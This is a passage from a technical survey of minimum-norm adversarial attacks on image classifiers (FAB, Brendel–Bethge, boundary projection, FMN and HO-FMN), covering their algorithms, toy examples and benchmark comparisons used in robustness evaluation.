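### Projecting inside the box

DeepFool projects onto the flat boundary without considering the box constraint, then clips the result. FAB finds the nearest point on the part of the flat boundary that lies inside the box. Suppose the second toy input starts at 0.9, so δ₂ cannot exceed 0.1. DeepFool's projection, (0.12, 0.16), becomes (0.12, 0.1) after clipping, where the margin is still 0.24. The exact projection is (0.2, 0.1), which is on the boundary and has length 0.224.

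For an input with d entries, finding this point takes O(d log d) time, about the same as sorting the entries. Under ℓ2, each entry moves by a common factor times its gradient until it hits the edge of the box. Sorting the factors at which entries reach their limits makes it easy to find the factor that brings the approximate margin to zero. Under ℓ∞, all entries move by the same amount until they hit their limits, and a similar sort works. Under ℓ1, the projection changes the most sensitive entry as far as the box allows, then the next most sensitive, and so on. Hein and Andriushchenko proved the time bound for all three norms in 2017.

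Sometimes the flat boundary lies entirely outside the box. FAB then moves to the corner of the box that is closest to it.

Switching FAB to another norm only requires changing this projection and measuring distances in the new norm. Croce and Hein gave no version for ℓ0.

### Final search and restarts

The best adversarial example found, x_out, usually lies slightly past the boundary. After the last iteration, FAB looks for a closer one on the straight line between x_out and the original image. It estimates where the line crosses the boundary by interpolating the margin m between the true class and the class that the network predicts at x_out:

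x + (x_out − x) · m(x) / (m(x) − m(x_out)).

(The formula in the FAB paper adds the two margins in the denominator, which would move the point away from the original image.) FAB runs the network at the estimated point. If the point is adversarial, it replaces x_out, and otherwise it replaces x as the near end of the line. FAB does this three times, using three forward passes. In the toy example, a single interpolation reduces the perturbation from 0.201 to 0.2.

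FAB can also restart from a random point and keep the best result over all runs. It draws the point from a sphere around the original image, with a radius half the size of the smallest perturbation found so far. Each iteration takes two forward passes and one backward pass. This is one more forward pass than DDN takes, because FAB has to classify the new point before deciding whether to step back.

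### Why the scale of the logits does not matter

Multiplying all the logits by a positive number does not change FAB's output, because the factor multiplies both the gap between two logits and the gradient of that gap, so it cancels in the distance formula. With the toy logits multiplied by ten, the distance is 10/50, which is still 1/5. FAB also has no step size to tune, because the estimated distance to the boundary sets the length of each move.

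FAB uses the gradient of a logit difference. This gradient involves no exponential, so rounding becomes a problem only at far more extreme scales than it does for the cross-entropy gradient that DDN normalises.

Croce and Hein demonstrated the effect on a CIFAR-10 ResNet-110 that Pang and colleagues had trained with a new loss function as a defence. Pang and colleagues had reported 31.4% robust accuracy against ℓ∞ perturbations of size 8/255. PGD on the cross-entropy left robust accuracy at 90.2% with either of two step sizes, while FAB reduced it to 0.3%. When Croce and Hein divided the logits by a million before running PGD, robust accuracy fell to 12.9% with the default step size and 2.5% with a larger one. Most of the gap between PGD and FAB therefore came from the scale of the logits, and PGD with rescaled logits would have been enough to break this defence.

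### How FAB compared with other attacks

Croce and Hein used MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Restricted ImageNet, which groups some of the ImageNet photographs into a few broad classes. For each dataset, they used one model with ordinary training, one adversarially trained against ℓ∞ perturbations and one adversarially trained against ℓ2 perturbations. They measured robust accuracy at five perturbation sizes for each model and norm. The table gives the averages, and a lower figure means a stronger attack.

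| Dataset | Attack | ℓ∞ (%) | ℓ2 (%) | ℓ1 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST and CIFAR-10 | FAB, 100 runs | 45.47 | 35.57 | 29.46 |
| MNIST and CIFAR-10 | FAB, 10 runs | 46.18 | 36.41 | 33.26 |
| MNIST and CIFAR-10 | PGD, 100 runs | 46.07 | 44.94 | 49.51 |
| MNIST and CIFAR-10 | DeepFool | 58.81 | 56.10 | – |
| MNIST and CIFAR-10 | Carlini–Wagner | – | 45.09 | – |
| MNIST and CIFAR-10 | Linear Region Attack | – | 36.97 | – |
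| MNIST and CIFAR-10 | EAD | – | – | 35.79 |
| Restricted ImageNet | FAB, 10 runs (5 for ℓ1) | 27.83 | 33.24 | 38.12 |
| Restricted ImageNet | PGD, 10 runs (5 for ℓ1) | 26.91 | 31.75 | 40.64 |
| Restricted ImageNet | DeepFool | 35.61 | 45.69 | – |

The Linear Region Attack is an earlier, slower method by Croce and colleagues, and EAD is a variant of the Carlini–Wagner attack for ℓ1. The comparison does not include DDN. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, PGD ran for 150 iterations and FAB for 100, so each run used the same number of passes. PGD ran separately for each perturbation size, and Croce and Hein tuned its step size for each norm.

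Much of FAB's large lead under ℓ2 and ℓ1 comes from one model, the MNIST classifier that Madry and colleagues trained against ℓ∞ perturbations. Without that model, the ℓ2 averages are 39.57% for FAB with 100 runs, 40.25% for the Linear Region Attack and 40.85% for Carlini and Wagner's attack. Under ℓ1, again without that model, EAD averages 32.56%, which is almost as good as FAB's 32.06% with 100 runs and better than FAB's 33.79% with ten.

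On the Madry model itself, the attacks gave very different results. At an ℓ2 size of 1.5, Carlini and Wagner's attack left 77.6% robust accuracy and 100 runs of PGD left 77.0%, while FAB left 47.0% after one run, 20.6% after ten and 12.2% after a hundred. Rony and colleagues had measured 67.3% at the same size by pooling DDN, DeepFool and Carlini and Wagner's attack, an estimate that now looks far too high.

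Restarts helped much less on an ordinary CIFAR-10 model. At an ℓ2 size of 0.2, going from one run of FAB to a hundred lowered robust accuracy only from 42.4% to 41.8%. A single run with 100 iterations came within one percentage point of Carlini and Wagner's attack at all five ℓ2 sizes, although that attack tried 40 penalty weights with up to 10,000 iterations each.

FAB becomes slow with many restarts. For 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, ten runs took 1,209 seconds and a hundred took 12,093, compared with 3,691 for Carlini and Wagner's attack. PGD took 31,900 seconds to cover the five perturbation sizes under ℓ2 or ℓ∞. Skipping images that a smaller perturbation had already broken could reduce PGD's time, but Croce and Hein state that ten runs of FAB would still be much faster.

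On Restricted ImageNet, PGD did slightly but consistently better than FAB under ℓ∞ and ℓ2. Under ℓ∞, it led by 0.9 points on average and had the lowest robust accuracy in 13 of 15 cases. Under ℓ2, it led by 1.5 points and had the lowest in 14 of 15. Croce and Hein also lowered FAB's α_max to 0.05 and raised its η to 1.3 for this dataset, so FAB still needs a little tuning.

Croce and Hein tested their changes to DeepFool by adding them one at a time and attacking Madry and colleagues' MNIST model under ℓ∞. The weighted average improved on DeepFool even without the backward step. With the backward step, setting α to zero weakened the attack with either one run or a hundred, while restarts strengthened it. At a perturbation size of 0.35, the model's robust accuracy was 89.8% under DeepFool, 48.7% under one run of FAB and 23.8% under a hundred runs.

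A hundred runs of PGD did better still on this model, lowering its accuracy to 13.8% at the same perturbation size. At 0.325, FAB left accuracy at 81.3% and PGD at 64.7%. An evaluator relying on FAB alone would have considerably overestimated the model's robustness under the norm that its training had targeted.

### The targeted variant and AutoAttack

FAB computes the gradient of every logit at every iteration to compare the distances to all the rival classes. This is manageable with ten classes, but takes too much time and memory with the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. Croce and Hein added a targeted variant, which approximates only the boundary between the true class y and one chosen class t. It needs only the gradient of f_t − f_y, so the time and memory it takes do not grow with the number of classes. The target only guides the search, and any wrong prediction counts as a success. Each run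 uses a different target, taken from the classes with the highest logits after the true one.

In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) made this variant part of AutoAttack, a set of four attacks with fixed settings that they proposed as a minimum test for new defences. Two of the others, APGD-CE and APGD-DLR, are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size. APGD-CE uses the cross-entropy as its loss, and APGD-DLR uses a ratio of logit differences that does not depend on the scale of the logits. The fourth, Square Attack, uses random search and no gradients. An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it. AutoAttack works with a fixed budget, so it only checks whether FAB's perturbation is within that budget, not how small it is.

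Croce and Hein compared the two variants of FAB on 32 CIFAR-10 models, using five restarts for the untargeted variant and nine target classes for the targeted one. The targeted variant gave a lower robust accuracy on 29 models. The largest reduction was on a model by Ding and colleagues, from 47.18% to 42.47%. On MNIST, the untargeted variant was better for eight of nine models.

Targeting helped APGD-DLR more than it helped FAB and reversed their ranking. Without targets, FAB gave a lower robust accuracy than APGD-DLR on 31 of the 32 CIFAR-10 models. With targets, it was lower on only five and tied on one. FAB was still useful in the ensemble, because different attacks can succeed on different images. For one model by Wang and Zhang, robust accuracy was 31.19% under targeted FAB alone and 33.61% under targeted APGD-DLR alone, but 29.35% under the four attacks together.

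FAB also failed badly on two models in the same study. On a model by Xiao and colleagues, targeted FAB did not fool the classifier on any image, so robust accuracy stayed at the clean accuracy of 79.28%. Square Attack reduced it to 20.44%. On a model by Chan and colleagues, robust accuracy was 58.13% under FAB and 0.53% under APGD-DLR. Croce and Hein had described FAB as resistant to gradient masking, but being unaffected by the scale of the logits evidently does not protect it from every form of masking.

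FAB is also unsuitable for classifiers with a random component, because it returns points so close to the decision boundary that a small random change in the classifier can make the prediction correct again. On one such model, JEM-10, robust accuracy at an ℓ∞ perturbation size of 8/255 was 63.07% under FAB and 11.69% under APGD-CE.

The AutoAttack documentation (Croce and Hein, 2020) lists targeted FAB with nine target classes as part of the standard version. A version that needs more computation adds untargeted FAB with five restarts, and the version for randomised defences omits FAB. The standard version has been the default test of RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust models, since October 2020. *RobustBench*, the paper that introduced the leaderboard, also invites evaluations with attacks adapted to a particular defence, so that new defences do not learn to resist only AutoAttack.

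*Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) reports that the leaderboard covered more than 120 defences by 2022 and showed each model's best known robust accuracy next to AutoAttack's figure. In a May 2026 copy of its package page, RobustBench still refers to "default standardized attacks" and offers to add better ones. FAB thus remains in wide use, mostly as one part of a fixed-budget test, although it was designed to avoid choosing a budget.

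### The Brendel–Bethge attack: starting from the wrong side

FAB starts at the original image, where a defence may have made the gradients useless. Brendel, Rauber and colleagues (2019), in *Accurate, reliable and fast robustness evaluation*, start instead from an image the classifier already gets wrong, however far it is from the original. They took this idea from an earlier attack of theirs that used only a model's decisions, and added gradients. The method is now usually called the Brendel–Bethge attack, after its first and last authors.

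In their experiments, the starting point was the closest image in the dataset to which the model gave a different label. A binary search of up to ten steps on the line between that image and the original finds a point z on the boundary. The attack then moves along the boundary towards the original image. At each iteration, it looks for the step s that solves

minimise ‖z + s − x‖_p

subject to m(z) + g·s = 0, ‖s‖₂² ≤ r, and every pixel of z + s between 0 and 1,

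where g is the gradient of the margin at z. The first condition keeps the new point on the flat approximation of the boundary. The second limits the step to a region in which that approximation should be reliable, known as a trust region. FAB has no such limit and uses the small weight α to stay near the current point.

Starting from (0, 0.25) on the toy boundary, with r = 0.0025, the attack can move by at most 0.05 per iteration. Under ℓ2, it goes to (0.04, 0.22), then (0.08, 0.19), then (0.12, 0.16), which is the true minimum. All three points lie on the boundary. On a curved boundary, a step would end slightly off the boundary, and the first condition would bring the next step back to it.

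The optimization problems for ℓ0, ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ differ only in the norm in the objective, but each needs its own solution method. General-purpose solvers were too slow and numerically unstable for images, so Brendel and colleagues derived an iterative algorithm for each norm from the problem's dual, an equivalent problem whose unknowns are the multipliers of the constraints. They state that solving the problem this way adds little to the running time. Counts of gradients or queries don't include this extra work, but Pintor and colleagues later timed both this attack and FAB.

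Brendel and colleagues tested the attack on six models, five of them with defences. They tried up to 96 settings for each competing attack and ran each setting five times. The table shows the median ℓ2 perturbation of untargeted attacks over 1,000 images.

| Model | Carlini–Wagner | DDN | Brendel–Bethge |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, adversarially trained (Madry and colleagues) | 3.24 | 1.59 | 1.15 |
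| MNIST, provable defence (Kolter and Wong) | 2.78 | 1.95 | 1.62 |
| MNIST, defensive distillation | 1.09 | 1.07 | 1.07 |
| CIFAR-10, adversarially trained (Madry and colleagues) | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.72 |
| Small ImageNet images, logit pairing | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| ImageNet, ordinary ResNet-50 | 0.14 | 0.24 | 0.13 |

DDN came close to the Brendel–Bethge attack on two of the models, but its median perturbation on the Madry MNIST model was 38% larger. FAB's mean on that model was 1.12, close to the Brendel–Bethge median of 1.15. Means and medians are not directly comparable, but FAB and the Brendel–Bethge attack approach the boundary from opposite sides, so their agreement is good evidence that DDN misses much closer adversarial examples on this model.

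The ImageNet result reverses the ranking in DDN's paper. Brendel and colleagues tuned Carlini and Wagner's attack thoroughly and got a median of 0.14, compared with 0.24 for DDN. The two studies used different networks, but the reversal supports the suspicion that poor settings had weakened Carlini and Wagner's attack in the 2018 comparison.

Under ℓ∞, Brendel and colleagues chose a perturbation size for each model and compared the model's accuracy under each attack. Their attack lowered the accuracy of the ordinary ResNet-50 to 37.0%, compared with 51.0% for PGD and 50.2% for PGD with Adam. On the CIFAR-10 model, all three attacks left accuracy between 57.0% and 57.1%. Under ℓ1, EAD's median perturbation on the Madry MNIST model was about five times as large as that of the Brendel–Bethge attack. Results for targeted attacks were similar, except that under ℓ∞, PGD with Adam lowered the logit-pairing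 model's accuracy to 0.6%, slightly below the 0.9% for the Brendel–Bethge attack.

The ℓ2 version was usually close to its final result after 10 to 20 queries to the model, whereas Carlini and Wagner's attack often needed several hundred. Brendel and colleagues describe their attack as at least on par with DDN in query efficiency. These figures are optimistic for every attack in the comparison, because they picked the best settings separately for each model and number of queries. Somebody attacking an unfamiliar model would not know those settings in advance.

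The Brendel–Bethge attack seems to depend less on good settings than its competitors do. Making its trust region a hundred times too large or too small changed the results by less than 15%, whereas a learning rate ten times too large or too small worsened the results of Carlini and Wagner's attack by almost 50%. Going from five runs and eight settings to one of each had a larger effect on the Brendel–Bethge attack, worsening its results by about 15% to 19%, much the same as for PGD and Carlini and Wagner's attack.

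### Boundary projection: a good result in 20 gradients

*Walking on the Edge* (Zhang, Avrithis and colleagues, 2019) introduced boundary projection (BP), an ℓ2-only attack designed to need only about 20 gradients per image, partly so that it could run inside adversarial training. Like DDN, BP uses the normalised gradient of the cross-entropy and produces images with 256 levels per pixel. Zhang et al. thought DDN lost time by going back and forth across the boundary, so they designed BP to move along it.

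BP has two stages. In the first, it takes increasingly large steps along the gradient until the classifier misclassifies the image. This took 3 of the 20 iterations on average on ImageNet. In the second stage, BP multiplies the current length of the perturbation by a factor γ below 1 to get a target length. It then moves at right angles to the gradient, which leaves the loss roughly unchanged, until the perturbation has that length. If the classifier labels the image correctly again, BP steps along the gradient until the length has grown by a factor of 1/γ. γ rises steadily towards 1 during the run, so the changes in length become smaller.

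On the toy classifier, suppose the first stage ends at (0, 0.26), where the margin is −0.04. With γ = 0.9, the target length is 0.234, and BP moves to about (0.039, 0.231). The perturbation is 10% shorter, but the margin is still −0.04. DDN's step from the same point took the margin to about −0.10.

Keeping the loss constant has a drawback. On this straight boundary, BP would continue to (0.125, 0.166) and stop there, with a perturbation of length 0.208, which is 4% too long. The perturbation would then point along the gradient, so moving at right angles to the gradient could not shorten it. On a real network, the boundary curves and rounding disturbs each step, so the search need not get stuck in this way.

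Zhang and colleagues paid particular attention to rounding, because rounding can considerably change the size of perturbations as small as those on ImageNet. With 100 iterations, BP's mean perturbation there was 1.43 when they rounded the image only at the end and 0.32 when they rounded it after every iteration. Adjusting each step to allow for the rounding reduced the mean to 0.28.

"Walking on the Edge" compared BP with DDN on one network per dataset. The mean perturbation in the table was calculated after rounding, over successful attacks only.

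| Attack | Gradients | MNIST: success, mean ℓ2 | CIFAR-10: success, mean ℓ2 | ImageNet: success, mean ℓ2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDN | 20 | 82%, 1.40 | 100%, 0.63 | 99%, 1.18 |
| BP | 20 | 100%, 1.45 | 97%, 0.49 | 100%, 0.35 |
| DDN | 100 | 100%, 1.41 | 100%, 0.21 | 100%, 0.43 |
| BP | 100 | 100%, 1.37 | 97%, 0.30 | 100%, 0.28 |

On ImageNet, BP found smaller perturbations with 20 gradients than DDN did with 100. A run of 100 iterations took 1.17 seconds per image for BP and 1.46 for DDN, so the time per iteration was similar. On CIFAR-10 with 100 gradients, DDN's mean perturbation was 30% smaller than BP's, and DDN never failed. On MNIST with 100 gradients, the two attacks' mean perturbations were within 3% of each other.

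The comparison at 20 gradients is unfair to DDN. Zhang and colleagues left the rate at which DDN changes its radius at 0.05, a value meant for runs of 100 iterations. At that rate, 20 iterations can shrink the radius from 1 only to 0.36, which is larger than the mean perturbation DDN found on CIFAR-10 in 100 iterations. Rony and colleagues' formula gives a rate of about 0.23 for 20 iterations. A faster rate might have improved DDN's results, though it would also have made the search coarser.

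The results for Carlini and Wagner's attack need similar caution. With five penalty weights and 20 iterations for each, its mean perturbation on ImageNet was 1.70, about six times that of BP with the same number of gradients. But Carlini and Wagner's attack rounds only at the end, and BP's perturbations were five times as large when it did the same. Much of the gap may therefore come from the way Zhang and colleagues measured distance.

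Adversarial training with BP, at 20 iterations per example, produced a more robust MNIST model than training with DDN. The strongest attack needed a mean perturbation of 2.73 against the BP-trained model, 2.27 against the DDN-trained one and 1.37 against the ordinary one. On CIFAR-10 the two kinds of training gave almost equal robustness, with mean perturbations of 0.69 and 0.68.

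## 2021: adapting the norm limit for four norms

FAB and the Brendel–Bethge attack cover several norms but must solve an extra optimization problem at every iteration. DDN needs little computation per iteration but works only for ℓ2. The Fast Minimum-Norm attack (FMN), which Pintor and colleagues released in February 2021 and presented at NeurIPS later that year, handles ℓ0, ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ with about as much computation per iteration as DDN. Wieland Brendel, who co-developed the Brendel–Bethge attack, is one of FMN's four authors.

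### The two steps

FMN tracks a perturbation δ and a limit ε on its size. Each iteration runs one forward and one backward pass at the current image to get the margin m and its gradient g. FMN then updates the limit (the ε-step), followed by the perturbation (the δ-step).

The ε-step depends on what the search has found so far:

- If FMN has not yet found any adversarial example, it estimates how far away the boundary is and sets ε = ‖δ‖_p + m/‖g‖_q, using the dual norm ℓq.
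- If it has found one before but the classifier is right about the current image, it multiplies ε by 1 + γ.
- If the current image is adversarial, it stores δ if this is the smallest success so far, then multiplies ε by 1 − γ. If the result is still larger than the smallest success, it uses the size of that success instead.

The first rule is the distance formula from DeepFool and FAB, but FMN applies it only to the margin, so FMN needs one gradient instead of one per class. The other two rules are similar to DDN's.

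In the δ-step, FMN moves against the gradient of the margin by a fixed ℓ2 length α,

δ ← δ − α · g/‖g‖₂,

then projects δ onto the set of perturbations of size at most ε and clips the image to the box. This is an iteration of PGD with a budget that keeps changing.

Both γ and α fall during the run along a half cosine wave. For iteration k out of K,

γ_k = γ_K + ½(γ₀ − γ_K)(1 + cos(πk/K)).

Pintor and colleagues started γ at 0.05 or 0.3 and ended it at 0.0001. In a 1,000-iteration run that starts at 0.05, the norm limit changes by about 2.5% per iteration at the halfway point and by 0.13% with 100 iterations left.

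### Four projections

The δ-step changes between norms only in its projection and in the norm used to measure sizes. The table shows the projection's effect on the toy classifier with margin 1 − 3δ₁ − 4δ₂. The search starts at the original input, and a first step of length 1 leads to (0.6, 0.8).

| Norm | How FMN projects | First limit ε | (0.6, 0.8) after projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | Clip every entry to the range from −ε to ε | 1/7 ≈ 0.143 | (0.143, 0.143) |
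| ℓ2 | Shrink the vector to length ε if it is longer | 1/5 = 0.2 | (0.12, 0.16) |
| ℓ1 | Move all entries towards zero by the same amount, stopping each at zero, until the absolute values add up to ε | 1/4 = 0.25 | (0.025, 0.225) |
| ℓ0 | Keep the ε entries with the largest absolute values and set the rest to zero | 1 (assumed) | (0, 0.8) |

The first limit equals the true minimum distance for ℓ∞, ℓ2 and ℓ1, because the boundary is straight. The formula does not apply to ℓ0, so the table uses an assumed limit of one changed entry.

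In ℓ1, the first projection leaves a small change in the less sensitive input, and the margin is still 0.025. FMN therefore raises the limit by 0.025/4, to about 0.256, and takes another step. This time the projection reduces the first entry to exactly zero and gives (0, 0.256), which is adversarial and, as it should, changes only the more sensitive input. The limit then oscillates around 0.25 by smaller and smaller amounts.

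In ℓ2 and ℓ∞, the first iteration lands on the nearest boundary point. The margin there is zero, which FMN does not count as a success, and the estimated remaining distance is also zero, so in exact arithmetic the attack would never leave that point. This happens only because the boundary is perfectly straight. On a real network, the estimate almost always misses the boundary slightly.

### Why ℓ∞ needs such long steps

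Pintor and colleagues tried first steps of length 1, 5 and 10 for ℓ0, ℓ1 and ℓ2, and of length 10, 100 and 1,000 for ℓ∞, although no pixel can change by more than 1. They explain that a step with a fixed ℓ2 length is much smaller when measured in ℓ∞.

On the toy classifier, a step of length 0.1 leads to (0.06, 0.08). Both entries are below the limit of 0.143, so the projection changes nothing, which leaves a margin of 0.5. FMN needs two more steps before both entries reach the limit. A step of length 10 leads to (6, 8), which the projection cuts to (0.143, 0.143), so FMN reaches the best ℓ∞ perturbation in one iteration.

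The problem is larger for real images than for two inputs. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 entries, and a step of length 1 spread evenly over them changes each by only 0.018. Real gradients are also uneven. With a limit ε of 0.03 and a step of 1, only entries with a magnitude of at least 0.03 in the normalised gradient reach the limit, and most fall short. With a step of 1,000, a magnitude of 0.00003 is enough, so almost every entry ends up at plus or minus ε. With such a long step, FMN's ℓ2 gradient step acts much like the sign step that PGD uses for ℓ∞.

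### Five changes to DDN

Pintor and colleagues list five differences between FMN and DDN:

1. FMN projects onto the whole ball instead of rescaling to its surface, which makes the sparse norms possible.
2. FMN uses the margin instead of the cross-entropy, to reduce saturation. The distance estimate also needs the margin.
3. FMN needs no starting radius, because it estimates one from the first gradient.
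4. FMN lowers γ during the run instead of keeping it fixed, which damps the movement back and forth across the boundary.
5. FMN can start from an image the classifier already gets wrong, as the Brendel–Bethge attack does.

For the last option, FMN takes the difference between the original and the misclassified image and runs ten steps of binary search for the smallest ε at which the projected difference still fools the classifier. In ℓ2 it searches along the straight line between the two images, while in ℓ0 it copies over only the pixels that differ most.

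### Two ways of tuning

Pintor and colleagues compared FMN with the Carlini–Wagner attack, DDN, FAB and the Brendel–Bethge attack on 1,000 test images for each of seven models. Four were MNIST classifiers: an ordinary network, the ℓ∞-trained model of Madry and colleagues, the model Rony and colleagues had trained on DDN examples, and a model Zhang and colleagues had trained so that its robustness can be verified. The other three were adversarially trained CIFAR-10 models by Madry and colleagues, Carmon and colleagues, and Rony and colleagues.

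They tuned the attacks in two ways. In per-image tuning, they ran each attack 10 to 16 times on every image, with different settings or starting points, and kept the smallest perturbation. In per-dataset tuning, they chose one setting and used it for all images. The results are medians after 1,000 forward passes, which they call queries. In per-image tuning, each run gets 1,000 queries, so FMN's twelve runs (two values of γ, three step lengths and two starting points) used about 12,000 queries per image.

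The table shows untargeted results for three of the models. The first number in each cell is the median with per-image tuning and the second is the median with one setting.

| Norm | Attack | MNIST, Madry | MNIST, Zhang | CIFAR-10, Rony |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ0 | Brendel–Bethge | 8 / 152 | 94 / 145 | 13 / 32 |
| ℓ0 | FMN | 9 / 33 | 5 / 15 | 14 / 16 |
| ℓ1 | FAB | 3.08 / 225.7 | 109.4 / 312.3 | 8.79 / 20.48 |
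| ℓ1 | Brendel–Bethge | 5.81 / 49.83 | 5.44 / 46.99 | 8.62 / 17.13 |
| ℓ1 | FMN | 2.95 / 4.18 | 1.96 / 4.99 | 8.26 / 9.52 |
| ℓ2 | FAB | 1.36 / 1.59 | 2.97 / 16.30 | 0.94 / 1.06 |
| ℓ2 | Carlini–Wagner | 4.22 / 5.15 | – | 0.91 / 0.99 |
| ℓ2 | Brendel–Bethge | 1.34 / 1.82 | 1.61 / 4.57 | 0.91 / 1.10 |
| ℓ2 | DDN | 1.71 / 2.01 | 0.79 / 1.15 | 0.91 / 0.91 |
| ℓ2 | FMN | 1.23 / 1.42 | 0.94 / 1.56 | 0.91 / 0.91 |
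| ℓ∞ | FAB | 0.337 / 0.365 | 0.421 / 0.900 | 0.025 / 0.029 |
| ℓ∞ | Brendel–Bethge | 0.330 / 0.336 | 0.402 / 0.409 | 0.024 / 0.029 |
| ℓ∞ | FMN | 0.339 / 0.357 | 0.404 / 0.408 | 0.024 / 0.024 |

FMN's clearest advantage is in ℓ1, where it had the smallest median on all seven models, whether the attacks were tuned per image or used a single setting. In ℓ0, FMN and the Brendel–Bethge attack came within one pixel of each other on six of the seven models with per-image tuning, but with a single setting FMN was ahead on all seven, often by a wide margin. On Madry's MNIST model, the Brendel–Bethge median rose from 8 changed pixels with per-image tuning to 152 with a single setting.

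DDN remained competitive in ℓ2. With per-image tuning, FMN had the smallest median on five models and tied on a sixth, but most of its leads over the next best attack were under 5%. With one setting for all images, DDN was ahead on three models, FMN was ahead on three, and they tied on the seventh. DDN's best result was on Zhang's model, where its median was 16% below FMN's with per-image tuning and 26% below with one setting.

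In ℓ∞, the Brendel–Bethge attack found smaller median perturbations than FMN on Madry's and Zhang's MNIST models with per-image tuning, and on Madry's model with one setting for all images. The gaps were small except in targeted attacks on Madry's model, where the medians were 0.355 for Brendel–Bethge and 0.389 for FMN with per-image tuning, and 0.361 and 0.426 with one setting. In the targeted tests with one setting, FMN lost only the ℓ∞ comparison with Brendel–Bethge on Madry's model and the ℓ2 comparison with DDN on Zhang's model.

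Pintor and colleagues suggest that these robust models have noisy gradients and flat regions around the clean images, which would hinder FMN in its first steps. That can be only part of the explanation, because half of FMN's runs on each image started from a misclassified image rather than the clean one.

### How strong were the rivals?

Some of the competing attacks did worse in this comparison than in their own papers. Brendel and colleagues had reported a median ℓ2 perturbation of 1.15 for their attack on Madry's MNIST model. Pintor and colleagues got 1.34 from the same attack, even though they chose the best of many runs for every image. They started it from randomly chosen images of another class, while Brendel and colleagues had used the closest one. FMN's 1.23 is the best ℓ2 result for this model in the comparison, but it is worse than the 1.15 Brendel and colleagues had reported.

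The starting images may also explain why the Brendel–Bethge attack depended so much on tuning here. An unlucky random start could worsen its results far more than the poor trust regions that Brendel and colleagues had tested.

The Carlini–Wagner attack was at a disadvantage because its binary search was set to try nine penalty weights with up to 250 iterations each. Unless those trials stopped early, the budget of 1,000 queries covered only four of the nine weights. The attack's results therefore mostly show how poorly it performs on a small budget.

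### Time per query and number of queries

FMN runs faster than FAB and the Brendel–Bethge attack because it avoids the inner problems that they solve. The next table gives the average time per query on Madry's CIFAR-10 model, measured on an RTX 2080 Ti graphics card, and the number of queries each attack needed to come within 10% of its own result at 1,000 queries. All figures are for untargeted attacks.

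| Norm | Attack | Milliseconds per query, CIFAR-10 | Queries to within 10%, CIFAR-10 | Queries to within 10%, MNIST (Madry) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ0 | Brendel–Bethge | 46.5 | 497 | 43 |
| ℓ0 | FMN | 26.3 | 48 | 82 |
| ℓ1 | FAB | 84.0 | 124 | 242 |
| ℓ1 | Brendel–Bethge | 32.6 | 674 | 314 |
| ℓ1 | FMN | 27.3 | 48 | 363 |
| ℓ2 | FAB | 84.3 | 18 | 60 |
| ℓ2 | Carlini–Wagner | 25.9 | 67 | 799 |
| ℓ2 | Brendel–Bethge | 26.6 | 22 | 24 |
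| ℓ2 | DDN | 24.1 | 13 | 136 |
| ℓ2 | FMN | 24.9 | 28 | 94 |
| ℓ∞ | FAB | 84.6 | 50 | 50 |
| ℓ∞ | Brendel–Bethge | 61.3 | 20 | 17 |
| ℓ∞ | FMN | 24.8 | 22 | 10 |

Brendel and colleagues had said that their solver adds little to the running time. That holds in ℓ2, where each query took 7% longer than FMN's, but not in ℓ∞, where each took about two and a half times as long. FAB was slow in every norm because it computes a gradient for each class.

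The query counts are harder to interpret because they compare each attack with its own final result, so an attack that stalls early looks fast. On Zhang's model in ℓ2, FMN needed 190 queries and DDN 474, but DDN was still improving and finished with the smaller perturbation. Pintor and colleagues report that FMN needed more than 100 queries in 13 of 56 combinations of model, norm and attack type, though they write that it rarely needs more than 100 steps. Nearly all of the 13 were in ℓ0 or ℓ1, or on the Madry and Zhang MNIST models.

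### FMN against PGD on ImageNet

Pintor and colleagues also compared FMN with PGD on two ordinary ImageNet classifiers, ResNet-18 and VGG16. They tuned both attacks on 20 images, ran them for 1,000 queries on another 1,000 images, and counted how often each succeeded within a given perturbation size.

PGD should have an advantage in such a test, since it is given the perturbation size beforehand and FMN isn't. But FMN matched or beat PGD in all six cases. At an ℓ1 size of 1, FMN succeeded on 38.4% of images for ResNet-18, against 31.4% for PGD, and on 39.8% for VGG16, against 30.4%. At an ℓ2 size of 0.15, FMN led by 4 to 5 percentage points. At an ℓ∞ size of 0.0004, FMN succeeded on 55.2% of images for ResNet-18, against 51.0% for PGD, and both succeeded on 49.0% for VGG16.

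The ℓ∞ result may not show PGD at its best. The step sizes tried for PGD ran from 0.001 to 8. If those are absolute distances, which the paper does not make clear, even the smallest is two and a half times the ℓ∞ budget, and PGD could only have moved each pixel between the two ends of its allowed range. The budget is also about a tenth of one level in an 8-bit image, so ordinary image files could not store these perturbations.

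FMN improved on the published evaluation of one model, a CIFAR-10 classifier by Rony and colleagues. They had claimed 67.9% robust accuracy at an ℓ2 perturbation size of 0.5, and the best later evaluation had lowered that to 66.4%. FMN lowered it to 65.5%, though on only 1,000 images.

Pintor and colleagues write that FMN consistently finds smaller perturbations than competing attacks in ℓ0 and ℓ1 but only matches them in ℓ2 and ℓ∞, especially on robust models whose gradients may be misleading. They suggest averaging the gradient over slightly altered copies of the image, and adopting momentum, cyclical step sizes and restarts from the work on PGD.

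People who use FMN today will probably run a library version rather than the original code, which seems to make little difference. In ℓ1, Cinà and colleagues found that the original and two library versions had the same tightness score on each of three models. In ℓ0, the scores of the original and one library version differed by at most three points out of 100 on five models.

### HO-FMN: searching for the right configuration

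FMN still leaves its user to choose a step length, a rate for the limit and a loss. In ℓ∞, where the original had tried step lengths a hundredfold apart, that choice is a real burden. Floris, Mura and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Fast Minimum-Norm Attacks with Hyperparameter Optimization*, let a program make it. They kept the ε-step, since it adjusts only a single number, and made three parts of the δ-step interchangeable:

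- The loss could be the logit difference or the cross-entropy.
- The optimiser, which turns gradients into steps, could be plain gradient descent or Adam, with some variants of each.
- The schedule for the step size could be a cosine wave, a cosine wave with restarts, a set of fixed drops, or a rule that cuts the step whenever progress stalls.

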